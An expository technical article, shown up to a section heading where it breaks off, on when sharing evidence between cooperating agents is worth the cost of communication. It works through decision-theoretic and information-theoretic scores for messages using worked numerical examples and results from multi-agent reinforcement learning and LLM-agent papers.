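# Whether Shared Evidence Is Worth the Cost of Communication in Multi-Agent Learning

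## Agents with partial evidence, and what a message can cost

In multi-agent learning, several artificial agents learn to do a task together. The agents may be robots, game-playing programs or language models, and each usually sees only part of the situation. They can share evidence, meaning anything an agent has observed that bears on the right decision. Sharing it takes bandwidth, time and computation, and these demands can outweigh the benefit to the team.

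*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes a small case in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. The ordered and received types are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type, so each agent alone can only put the chance of a match at one half. After a single message naming the ordered type, the second agent knows whether the two match. To turn this into a decision, suppose that the second agent must either close the order or reopen it. Closing a correct order earns the team 10 points, closing a wrong one loses 30, and reopening earns nothing.

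### The standard model

Economists were the first to study such problems. In their team theory, people with the same goal but different information each choose an action. The original version covered a single decision. Computer scientists mostly use a model that runs over many steps, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proposed it in 2000 in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (reposted in 2013), because communication between agents is costly or impossible in many problems.

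*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates the model with two robots that have to meet on a grid. The state is the pair of their positions. Each robot observes only its own coordinates, and a robot that tries to move may stay where it was. A policy specifies which move a robot makes after any sequence of observations. Both robots receive the same reward, a small penalty for every move, so the best pair of policies brings them together soonest.

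To let the robots talk, one adds a set of messages and a price for each. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, define the result, the Dec-POMDP-Com, for two agents. Seven kinds of component describe the task and two describe the messages:

$$\underbrace{S,\; A_i,\; P,\; R,\; \Omega_i,\; O,\; T}_{\text{task}} \qquad \underbrace{\Sigma,\; C_\Sigma}_{\text{messages}}$$

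$S$ is the set of states, and $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ is the reward the whole team then gets. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can have, and $O$ gives the probability of each pair of observations. $T$ is the number of steps. $\Sigma$ is the set of messages, and $C_\Sigma$ gives the cost of sending each one. $\Sigma$ includes a null message, which stands for silence and has zero cost.

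Each agent now needs two policies, one for acting and one for talking:

$$\delta_i^A : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to A_i \qquad\qquad \delta_i^\Sigma : \Omega_i^* \times \Sigma^* \to \Sigma$$

The star means "any sequence of". Both policies take as input everything the agent has observed and every message it has received. The left-hand policy returns an action, and the right-hand policy returns a message, which may be the null message.

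Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, draw a firm line between messages and actions. An action changes the world. A message changes only what its recipients believe. They accept that the line can blur in practice, since a robot that sets off towards a meeting point gives information to any partner that can see it. In their model every step has the same order: the agents observe, update their beliefs, send messages, update their beliefs again, and only then act. The reward has a task part $R_A$ and a message part $R_\Sigma$ that is never positive, and the team wants the policies with the highest expected total:

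$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_A(s^t, a^t) + R_\Sigma(s^t, \sigma^t)\right]$$

So a message earns nothing by itself. Whatever it is worth has to come from better actions afterwards.

Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages are free, a team whose members share every observation and then act as well as they can does at least as well as a team with any other rule for communicating. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and intact, that agents forget nothing, and that they make the best possible use of what they receive. Working systems only partly meet these assumptions, so sharing could do harm even when messages are free. Free messages also make it easier to find the best policies. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, no harder than planning for a single agent with a partial view. When messages have a cost, it is NEXP-complete, and computer scientists generally believe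 that solving such problems exactly takes double-exponential time in the worst case.

Other versions of the model make messages late, noisy or intermittent, but in all of them the channel is independent of what the agents do. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) drops that restriction, so an agent's actions can affect whether it can communicate later. Its example is a medical evacuation by aircraft and boats whose communication links can fail.

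### Belief, information and the value of an action

A belief is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible states of the world. For a team that pools all its observations, Al-Husseini and colleagues give the rule by which a belief $b$ becomes a new belief $b'$ (with $P$ for the transition probabilities, as above):

$$b'(s') = \eta \, O(o' \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

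Here $a$ stands for the actions of all the agents and $o'$ for all their new observations. The sum updates the old belief for the effects of the actions. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the observations more likely, and $\eta$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. In the connector case the state does not change, so only the reweighting affects the belief. Suppose the message names the ordered type correctly nine times in ten. If the named type is the one the customer received, the recipient's belief in a match rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

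Pooling observations simplifies the problem, because a single belief then summarizes everything the team has seen. If agents don't pool, each must act on its own history without knowing what the others have observed.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

$Y$ is whatever the agent is unsure of, such as whether the connectors match. A belief of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, a belief of 0.9 has 0.47 bits, and a belief of 0 or 1 has 0 bits. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

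Mutual information is the average amount by which a message $M$ lowers that entropy:

$$I(Y; M) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid M)$$

The last term is the average entropy that remains once the recipient has the message. The mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the nine-in-ten message and 1 bit for a perfectly reliable one. Both figures hold only if the recipient knows which type the customer received. A recipient who doesn't know this learns nothing from the ordered type about whether the two types match.

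*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a more extreme example of evidence that is useful only in combination. Three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and the team must say whether the sum is odd. All three bits together give 1 bit of information about the answer, but any two give none, so two agents could exchange messages indefinitely without learning anything about it. The paper also proves that if the agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, no exchange of messages, however long, can add information about the answer. An exchange may still help a limited model, but only by making it do more computation.

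The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a belief has moved, from an old set of probabilities $q$ to a new set $p$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence for the move from 0.5 to 0.9 is 0.53 bits. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is this divergence averaged over the messages that might arrive. The divergence also measures changes in belief that leave entropy the same. If a message flips a belief in a match from 0.9 to 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, but the divergence is 2.5 bits.

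None of these quantities mentions reward. The action value, or Q-value, does. It is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now, holding belief $b$, and the team acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \Pr(o' \mid b, a)\, V^*(b')$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $V^*(b')$ is the best expected reward from the next belief onwards. The connector case ends after one decision, so only the left-hand sum matters. At a belief of 0.5, closing the order has a Q-value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, while reopening it has a Q-value of 0. At a belief of 0.9, the Q-value of closing rises to 6. Closing is the better action when the belief is above 0.75.

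Decision uncertainty, the recipient's uncertainty about the best action, can therefore differ from its uncertainty about the world. If closing earned 10 points whether or not the connectors matched, the recipient could have a full bit of entropy about the match and still be certain what to do.

### Learned vectors and written text

Researchers study messages in two kinds of system. In one, the agents learn what to send by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that shifts a policy towards whatever brought more reward. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, count three early designs as seminal. In CommNet, each agent receives a vector of numbers, the average of the other agents' hidden layers. In RIAL and DIAL, each agent sends a single binary or real-valued message. DIAL passes the training signal back through the message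 from recipient to sender, so the sender's network adjusts directly to what would have helped. This is impossible with discrete messages, and RIAL instead learns what to send through a separate reinforcement-learning procedure. Many later designs add a gate, which is a rule or small network that controls whether an agent sends a message at all.

These agents learn what their vectors mean through interaction and reward, without anyone specifying it. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the resulting codes are hard for people to read and tend to fail when the task or the teammates change.

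Language-model agents, by contrast, already know a human language when they start a task, so they can exchange facts with a stranger. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds team problems from real legal, financial, medical and software documents. In one problem, the team has to calculate a payroll tax. One participant knows that a worker called George received $5,012, and other participants hold the rest of the facts needed. Across eight language models and 12 collections of documents, teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that received all the same facts, even though every team as a whole had what it needed. This large gap does not come from lost messages alone, because the two conditions also differ in how the final decision is made.

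Such teams normally communicate in text, which is the only medium used in deployed systems, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026). In the laboratory, agents can also exchange internal states, and *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods for doing so. Some transmit embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Others transmit hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, or the key-value cache, the stored attention data that lets a model continue from a text without processing it again. Liu compares the 15 to 17 bits that one token (a word or piece of a word) can carry with a hidden state's raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. But most of those bits may have no bearing on the recipient's decision. People also cannot read such messages, which makes them harder to check.

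### What a message uses up

Messages between robots or sensors use limited bandwidth, and agents that share a channel compete for it. Messages also take time to arrive, which delays any action that depends on them. Goldman and Zilberstein add the work of computing the message and the risk that a competitor will learn something from it.

When language models communicate in text, the sender generates one token at a time and the recipient must process every token before replying, so computation grows with the length of the messages and the number of rounds. Exchanging internal states can avoid some of this computation. In early experiments in *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), a compressed cache was 8.5 times faster than text. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tracks six resources separately: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts at the problem, and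 calls to outside tools. Using less of one can mean using more of another. Chu and Shen note that a team that delivers fewer tokens may need more inference, the computation done by the models themselves.

### Three questions about a message

The connector case can separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a message informed the recipient, whether it changed the decision, and whether it improved the outcome by more than it cost.

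Suppose the message names the ordered type correctly only seven times in ten. It carries 0.12 bits and moves the recipient's belief in a match to 0.7 or 0.3. Both are below the 0.75 threshold for closing the order, so the recipient reopens it either way. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) contains a result of the same form about senders. A sender may first ask a question to find out what kind of recipient it faces, but even an answer that identifies the recipient very well has no value if the best message would have been the same for every kind. A message's value also depends on the recipient's other evidence. If two independent seven-in-ten messages both indicate a match, the belief rises to 0.84 and the recipient closes the order, although neither message would have been enough alone.

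A message can also change the decision but reduce the team's net reward. With the nine-in-ten message, the recipient closes the order half the time, for an expected 6 points, and otherwise reopens it, for 0 points. The message therefore raises the expected team reward from 0 to 3 points, and this increase is its value before cost. If producing, sending and reading the message costs the equivalent of 4 points, the team loses an average of 1 point each time it communicates.

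Worse, a message can influence the recipient without carrying any information. If the sender names a type at random and the recipient trusts the message completely, the recipient closes half of its orders on no evidence, and the team loses 5 points on average, before any deduction for sending the message. This channel would seem to work well to someone who measured only how often messages changed the recipient's behaviour. *Beyond Task Relevance* (2026), a study of agents that collaborate over wireless links, models these effects separately, with one term for how far a message pulls the recipient towards the sender's solution and another for the benefit it brings beyond that pull. A short note on why an attempt failed may help a good deal while pulling the recipient only weakly, whereas a complete solution can tie the recipient's next attempt much more closely to the sender's, whether or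 not the sender was right.

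## Defining what a message is worth to the recipient's decision

In the connector case, the value of a message was the expected reward with it minus the expected reward without it. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out this calculation in 1966, and researchers who study communicating agents still use it.

Suppose the recipient must choose between two routes. The risky route gives the team a reward of 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the recipient believes it is clear with probability 0.7. The safe route always gives a reward of 4. Without further information, the recipient takes the risky route, which has an expected reward of 7.

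Now suppose a teammate can see the risky route and will send a truthful report. Seven times in ten the report will be "clear", and the recipient will take the risky route and earn 10. Three times in ten it will be "blocked", and the recipient will take the safe route and earn 4. The expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, compared with 7 without the report, so the report is worth 8.2 − 7 = 1.2.

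In general, let $b$ be the recipient's belief before the message and $b_m$ its belief after receiving message $m$. With $Q$ for the action value, as before, and $c$ for the cost of producing, sending and reading the message:

$$\text{net value} = \underbrace{\sum_m \Pr(m)\, \max_a Q(b_m, a)}_{\text{choose after the message}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_a Q(b, a)}_{\text{choose without it}} \;-\; c$$

The report in the example pays for itself only if it costs less than 1.2.

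The report's value depends on what the recipient believed beforehand. If the risky route is clear with probability $p$, the recipient earns on average the larger of $10p$ and 4 without the report, and $4 + 6p$ with it. The report is then worth 0.4 when $p$ is 0.9, 1.2 when it is 0.7, 2.4 when it is 0.4 and 0.6 when it is 0.1. Its value is highest at 0.4, where the two routes look equally good, while the entropy of the recipient's belief is highest at 0.5.

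A report's value also depends heavily on its reliability. At the original belief of 0.7, a report that is right nine times in ten is worth 0.66, but one that is right eight times in ten is worth only 0.12. A report that is right three times in four is worth nothing, because the recipient would do better on the risky route even after hearing "blocked".

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

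None of these values is negative, and none could be for an ideal decision-maker. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates the proof and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

The route example makes the proof easy to follow. Each entry below is the probability of a report multiplied by a route's reward after that report.

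| | Risky route | Safe route | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report is "clear" | 7 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Report is "blocked" | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 8.2 |

Without the report, the recipient has to pick one column and take everything in it. With the report, it can pick the larger entry in each row. Those larger entries can never add up to less than a single column does. If $g(k, j)$ is the entry for report $k$ and action $j$, then

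$$\sum_k \max_j g(k, j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k, j)$$

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best after every possible report. This includes the case where the recipient already knows what the report will be.

"Ideal" here covers the assumptions Skyrms lists: the decision-maker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, it then chooses the best action, and learning something does not itself change the situation. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the last assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is.

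Other exceptions are less obvious. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would enjoy the novel less after learning who the villain is. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person will choose if no evidence favours either. By choosing without evidence, the person can expect to win the dollar. A note that names the right box nine times in ten would lower the expected winnings to 90 cents, because the person would follow the note. (Schwarz assumes here that people judge an act by what it would cause.)

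For teams of agents, though, the important restriction is that the theorem uses the decision-maker's own probabilities. In the connector case, a recipient that fully trusted a sender naming types at random would expect to gain from the messages, yet the team lost 5 points on average. The theorem still holds for what the recipient expected, but that expectation was wrong, which is one reason real teams can lose from free information.

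### Scoring one message at a time

The figure of 1.2 is an average over the reports that might arrive. To train a sender, or to choose which messages to send, it would help to have a score for each message. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, propose one. Their system, SeqComm-DFL, ranks the agents by how much the team gains when each goes first. The agents then act in that order, and each takes account of the messages from those ahead of it. The score of a message $m_i$ from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

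$$\Delta Q_j(m_i) = \max_a Q_j(o_j, m_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, \varnothing, a)$$

Here $o_j$ is the recipient's own observation, and $\varnothing$ is the null message, a vector of zeros. The score is the best Q-value with the message minus the best Q-value without it. Amoh and colleagues intend it to be zero for any information that does not improve the decision, however many bits the message carries.

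In the route example it doesn't work out that way:

| Report | Probability | Q-value difference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 0.7 | 10 − 7 = +3 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| "Blocked" | 0.3 | 4 − 7 = −3 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Q-value difference is −3 for "blocked", although this report saves the team from a blocked route, and +3 for "clear", although the recipient would have taken the risky route anyway. The differences are misleading because they compare Q-values computed under different beliefs. The 7 was the recipient's forecast before it knew the route was blocked. Without the report, the team would have earned 0 on that trip.

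The corrected score judges both actions by the belief after the message. It comes from the economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, who define the value of a piece of news as

$$v(m) = Q(b_m, a_m) - Q(b_m, a_0)$$

where $a_m$ is the best action after the message and $a_0$ is the action the recipient would have taken without it. This score is never negative, and it is zero if the message leaves the action unchanged. If rewards are in money, it is also the most a buyer could have paid for the news without regretting it afterwards.

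The two averages agree because a recipient's belief before the message is the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards. The old action is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average after the message, the same as before. A learned network's estimates may not satisfy this equality. Suppose a poorly trained network valued the risky route at 5 instead of 7 when given the null message. The average Q-value difference would rise from 1.2 to 3.2 with no improvement in the reports. The corrected score would stay at 1.2, since it uses the null message only to determine which action the recipient would have taken.

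The choice of score matters most when messages are expensive. Since only "blocked" changes the decision, the teammate could send that report and otherwise stay silent. The recipient would take the risky route after silence, the team would keep the whole 1.2, and the teammate would send a message on only three trips in ten. Sending would then be worthwhile at any cost below 4 per message. A sender that went by the Q-value difference would do the opposite, sending "clear" and withholding "blocked". If the recipient drew no conclusion from silence, it would take the risky route every time, and the messages would have cost something and gained nothing. (Some planners compute the value of sending afresh as a task unfolds.)

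The corrected score still applies to only one message at a time. When several arrive, the credit each one gets can depend on the order. In the earlier problem with three random bits, a recipient that holds one bit gets its entire gain from the second message, whichever sender goes first. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the expected total is the same in either order.

### Training on the score

SeqComm-DFL also trains on its score. The loss includes the negative of the average $\Delta Q$ over all pairs of sender and recipient, so training pushes the scores up. High scores after training are therefore not independent evidence that the messages helped.

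Two further terms have a similar effect. The first rewards influence and grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recipient's action probabilities with and without the message. The second penalizes the critic, the network that estimates the Q-values, whenever its estimates with the real message and with the null message differ by less than a set margin. Amoh and colleagues add this penalty because a sender can learn nothing from a critic that ignores messages. But the penalty also builds a difference into the Q-values whether or not the message justifies one.

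Rewarding the score could even encourage false reports. Suppose the risky route is blocked and the critic's estimates assume that reports are true. A false "clear" would score +3 and a true "blocked" −3, so this term alone would favour the false report. Rewarding the corrected score would be no safer, because it would favour "blocked" on every trip. Other parts of SeqComm-DFL's training work against these incentives by fitting the critic to rewards from the environment. An accurate critic would soon stop responding to a report that never varied.

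Early in training, when the critic is still unreliable, Amoh and colleagues estimate a message's score from sampled runs by subtracting the average return with the null message from the average return with the message. If both sets of runs start from the same true state, this gives the right scores in the route example, 4 for "blocked" and 0 for "clear". As training goes on, they gradually replace these estimates with the critic's, so the meaning of a message's score can change.

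Team reward is the better evidence. Amoh and colleagues compare SeqComm-DFL with two other methods. SeqComm, an earlier system, also sends messages in sequence but does not train on the value score. Optimal Model Design (OMD) learns a model of the world meant to support good decisions, and its agents do not communicate.

| Task | SeqComm-DFL | SeqComm | OMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, reward in later runs | 29.3 | 21.0 | −81.6 |
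| StarCraft, wins across four original maps | 59–78% | 45–65% | 31–52% |
| StarCraft, wins in one newer, varied scenario | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Spreading out over a space, reward | −110.6 | −118.9 | −114.2 |

In the hospital task, three simulated specialists treat 100 patients. Each specialist sees a patient's hidden risk only if the condition falls within its own specialty, and the team is penalized for giving strong treatment blindly. Messages can therefore contribute a lot, and most of the gain came from communicating at all. SeqComm scored about 103 points more than OMD, although OMD's average is hard to interpret because three of its ten runs collapsed.

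Training on the value score added much less. The score of 29.3 comes from a configuration that Amoh and colleagues selected for its stability. Another configuration ran locally, as SeqComm did, and scored 25.5. That is 4.5 points higher than SeqComm, or about one standard error with ten runs each. The reward includes no penalty for sending messages, so all of these gains are measured before any such penalty is subtracted.

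A more direct test is to remove the value term and train the rest of the system as before. In an earlier set of hospital runs, this lowered the reward from −48.3 to −54.1, a drop of 12%. Amoh and colleagues report the same 12% drop for one of the StarCraft maps, and their StarCraft figures for two other components also match the hospital figures. Their detailed results for those components cover only the hospital, so the StarCraft figures are weak evidence that the value term also helps in StarCraft.

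On the four original StarCraft maps, SeqComm-DFL won 13 to 15 percentage points more often than SeqComm. In the newer version, which generates its battles at random, all three methods almost always lost, and removing the value term did not hurt performance. Those runs lasted only about 0.29 million steps. QMIX, a standard method without communication, won 26% of its battles after ten times as many steps, so these runs don't show how SeqComm-DFL would do with full training.

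The results for spreading out depended on team size. With five agents, OMD beat SeqComm-DFL by 72 and 183 points in the two versions of the task. With eight agents, SeqComm-DFL led by 301 and 132 points, but scores varied so much between runs that neither lead is reliable.

### When it pays to learn about the recipient

The same definition of value applies to information that helps a sender choose which message to send. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* is named after the probability that a recipient will understand a message as a different task from the one the sender meant. This probability differs between language models, so a sender that does not know which model it is writing to might ask it a question first. The value of the question is the expected loss if the sender chooses its message now, minus the expected loss if it chooses after hearing the answer. Asking is worthwhile only if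 this value is larger than the cost of the question.

Let $J_j(e)$ be the expected loss from sending message $j$ once the sender has learned $e$ about the recipient. Averaged over everything the sender might learn, the value of the information is

$$\underbrace{\min_j \sum_e \Pr(e)\, J_j(e)}_{\text{choose before learning}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_e \Pr(e)\, \min_j J_j(e)}_{\text{choose after learning}}$$

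This is the same comparison as in Good's proof, with losses in place of rewards. The first theorem in *Prospective Interpretation Risk* states that the value is never negative and is zero exactly when one message is best for every kind of recipient the sender might face.

The theorem also shows that if, with probability at least $\alpha$, the sender's default message is worse than the best one by at least $\gamma$, then the information is worth at least $\alpha\gamma$. The route example has the same structure, since the default action is worse by 4 with probability 0.3, which gives the same value as before, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

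In one of the paper's experiments, telling a sender which model it was writing to had almost no value. The sender rewrote 1,579 questions for five language models, using predictions of which wordings each model would misread. The researchers measured misreading by asking each model separately to pick out the task from a short list of descriptions, which is only a proxy for how a model understands a message while it is working. Errors fell from 4.16% for the original questions to 2.31% for the rewritten ones, and to 2.30% when the sender was told exactly which model it was writing to. When the sender instead treated all five models as equally likely, only 2 of its 7,895 choices changed. The most useful repair was stating what kind of answer the question required, which helped every model.

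A second theorem shows that the number of bits an answer carries about the recipient sets a ceiling on the value of the question, and that each additional bit raises the ceiling by no more than the one before. The actual value can be far below the ceiling. In the route example, the report that is right three times in four carries 0.16 bits and is worth nothing. If the teammate instead notices only 28% of blockages but never raises a false alarm, its reports also carry 0.16 bits but are worth 0.34, because every alarm changes the decision and saves 4.

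Guaranteeing that information will be worth something requires stronger assumptions. Amoh and colleagues prove such a result for teams in which each agent's mistakes add a separate loss and the messages supply all the information the agents lack. The gain they guarantee rises with the amount of information about the best action that an agent cannot get from its own observations, but it is zero until that amount exceeds 1 bit. An agent with two possible actions never lacks more than 1 bit, so the result guarantees no gain in the route example, even though the report there is worth 1.2.

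*Prospective Interpretation Risk* also compares two rules for choosing when to ask a question, over 99,435 trials with the same five models. One rule uses the expected value of the answer. The other uses information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the sender's belief about which model it faces. Under each rule, the sender could ask a question in one trial out of five.

| Rule | Misreadings | Trials in which the sender's best guess was the right model |
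|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 3.84% | 24.6% |
| Ask by information gain | 3.83% | 28.5% |
| Ask by expected value | 3.79% | 28.3% |
| Always ask | 3.80% | 44.0% |
| Know the model from the start | 3.77% | 100% |

The value-based rule closed 78% of the performance gap between never asking and knowing the model, compared with 5% for the information-gain rule, although the two rules identified the model about equally often. Asking every time identified the model far more often but did no better than the value-based rule, because the answers rarely changed which message the sender preferred.

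Even perfect knowledge of the model would have prevented only about 6 misreadings in every 10,000 trials. On a second set of questions, the value-based rule closed 76% of an even smaller gap, but chance could explain that result. A variant with no fixed quota, which asked whenever the expected value exceeded the cost, slightly lowered the share of tasks the models completed correctly on that second set.

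The calculation also requires estimates fine-grained enough to distinguish between the options. One variant replaced the trained predictors of misreading with a language model's ratings of how useful each message would be. These ratings were so coarse that, for every question, one message was rated best or tied for best for all five models. Every query therefore had a computed value of zero, so the sender never asked anything, and 4.42% of its messages were misread.

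## Measuring how far a message reduces uncertainty

Several groups of researchers have used the fall in the recipient's uncertainty as a stand-in for a message's value because it is easier to calculate. A team can calculate the change in entropy from the recipient's probabilities alone, without the good estimates of each action's reward that it would need to calculate value.

Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simple version for a speaker who sees the full state and a listener who keeps a probability for every possible state. The score of message $m_t$ is the fall in the listener's entropy when it arrives:

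$$H(m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}) - H(m_1, \dots, m_t)$$

Zaiem and Bennequin wanted to evaluate a way of communicating without relying on any particular task. They say the listener can assign probabilities to actions instead of states, so that the entropy of those probabilities measures the listener's uncertainty about what to do.

The two versions can give different results. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Rooms 1 and 2 are to the left, rooms 3 and 4 are to the right, and the recipient only has to turn the correct way. Learning that the target is on the left lowers the entropy over rooms from 2 bits to 1, and so does learning that its room number is odd. But only learning the side reduces the recipient's uncertainty about which way to turn, which falls from 1 bit to 0.

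Entropy over actions is closer to what a team cares about, but it is easy to misread. The easiest probabilities to obtain are those in the recipient's policy, which may be spread over several actions because those actions are equally good. For example, a recipient that picks at random between two equally good routes has 1 bit of entropy over its actions but would gain nothing from a message.

### Three sensors

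A fall in entropy can also be worthless when uncertainty about the state and uncertainty about the action are the same. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the recipient earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise. The recipient and two teammates each have an independent sensor reading that is right 70% of the time, and the teammates report theirs truthfully.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the rule for combining independent reports $r_1, \dots, r_n$ about a state $Y$ that is either 0 or 1:

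$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\Pr(Y=0 \mid r_1, \dots, r_n)} = \log \frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{\Pr(Y=0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Pr(r_k \mid Y=1)}{\Pr(r_k \mid Y=0)}$$

With even starting odds, the first term on the right is zero. Each reading in favour of state 1 adds log(0.7/0.3), and each reading against it subtracts the same amount. The recipient's belief in state 1 therefore depends only on how many more readings favour it than oppose it. That belief is 0.7 for a margin of one reading, 0.845 for two and 0.927 for three.

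| Reports received | Expected entropy | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 bits | 70.0% |
| One | 0.781 bits | 70.0% |
| Two | 0.695 bits | 78.4% |

The first report lowers the expected entropy by 0.100 bits but does not improve the recipient's choices at all. It either confirms the state that the recipient already favoured or produces a tie, so it never gives the recipient a reason to switch. The second report lowers the entropy by slightly less, 0.086 bits, and raises the success rate by 8.4 percentage points. (As with the three random bits, whichever report arrives second gets the credit.)

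In 42% of cases, the first report contradicts the recipient's own reading, and the recipient's entropy rises from 0.881 to 1 bit even though the teammate has told the truth. A sender trained on the entropy drop of each message would be penalized for these reports and rewarded for ones that confirmed what the recipient already thought. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a study of models that look up documents, likewise notes that a rational agent never expects to lose information, but a particular document can still raise its entropy. The study's example is a misleading or "poisoned" document, whereas here an honest disagreement is enough.

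The mismatch is complete once the recipient has both reports. It changes its choice only if both contradict its own reading, which happens in 21% of cases. It then goes from assigning probability 0.7 to one state to assigning 0.7 to the other, so its entropy is unchanged. The entire fall in entropy comes from the 37% of cases in which all three readings agree and the reports don't change the choice.

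One way to avoid this is to predict the recipient's choice. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), a sender predicts what each teammate would choose with and without a message, then uses its own, better-informed belief to compare the expected results. In a simulated rescue, a message claiming a survivor has high value if a teammate would otherwise have gone to the same survivor. The paper compares this measure with three simpler ones that don't model what the recipient will do: the size of the change in shared belief, the length of the message and the age of the information.

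### NDQ: information about the recipient's action

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*, developed an influential alternative. Their method, NDQ, trains agents to act mostly on their own observations and to send messages only occasionally. It favours messages that carry information about the recipient's action. For sender $i$, the communication objective is to maximize

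$$\sum_{j} \Big( I(A_j; M_{ij} \mid T_j, M_{(-i)j}) - \beta\, H(M_{ij}) \Big)$$

$A_j$ is the action recipient $j$ selects, $M_{ij}$ is the message from $i$ to $j$, $T_j$ is the recipient's own history, and $M_{(-i)j}$ are the messages $j$ gets from everyone else. The mutual information therefore measures only what this message adds to what the recipient already has. The second term keeps messages short. Without it, the sender could give every history its own distinctive message, and the useless messages would be hard to identify. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

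Calculating the mutual information directly is impractical, so Wang and colleagues train another network to predict the recipient's action from its history and the messages it receives. The accuracy of these predictions gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Each component of a message is a random number with a variance of 1, and training pulls its average towards zero unless the component helps with the prediction. The team can later drop components with averages close to zero.

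One of the test tasks has a chain of three scanners and two areas. Area 1 always contains a target worth 20 points. Area 2 contains a target worth 30 points half the time. Two neighbouring scanners must scan an area together to locate its target, and each scan deducts 5 points. When area 2 has a target, scanners 2 and 3 should scan it and scanner 1 should not scan. Otherwise, scanners 1 and 2 should scan area 1. This policy earns an average of 15 points per step, but scanner 1 can follow it only if it learns from a message whether area 2 has a target. QMIX, which doesn't use messages, averaged 12.5 points. A team earns the same average if scanner 1 scans on every step and wastes 5 points on half of them, so the missing message is worth 2.5 points per step.

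With $\beta$ at 0.001, NDQ learned the efficient solution, in which scanner 3 sends scanner 1 a single bit. With $\beta$ at 0.00001, scanners 2 and 3 both sent scanner 1 a message, although one would have been enough. With $\beta$ at 1, every message was too weak and was cut. The messages the team sent therefore depended on $\beta$, which weighs one amount of information against another, not against points. A designer who knows how many points a message takes from the team's score must still find the right setting by trial.

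Wang and colleagues also tested NDQ on six StarCraft maps, after reducing each unit's sight range from 9 to 2. Dropping 80% of the messages did not significantly hurt the team's performance, but dropping all of them sharply lowered its win rate.

Mutual information between a message and an action measures influence, whether or not that influence is useful. In the three-sensor example, the recipient faces a tie in 42% of cases after one report. If it breaks ties in favour of its own reading, its choice never depends on the report, and the mutual information is zero. If it breaks ties in favour of the teammate's report, its choice always matches the report, and the mutual information is 0.98 bits. The recipient is right 70% of the time under both rules. NDQ also trains its message encoder on team reward, and only that part of its training favours useful influence over useless influence.

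### T2MAC: counting evidence

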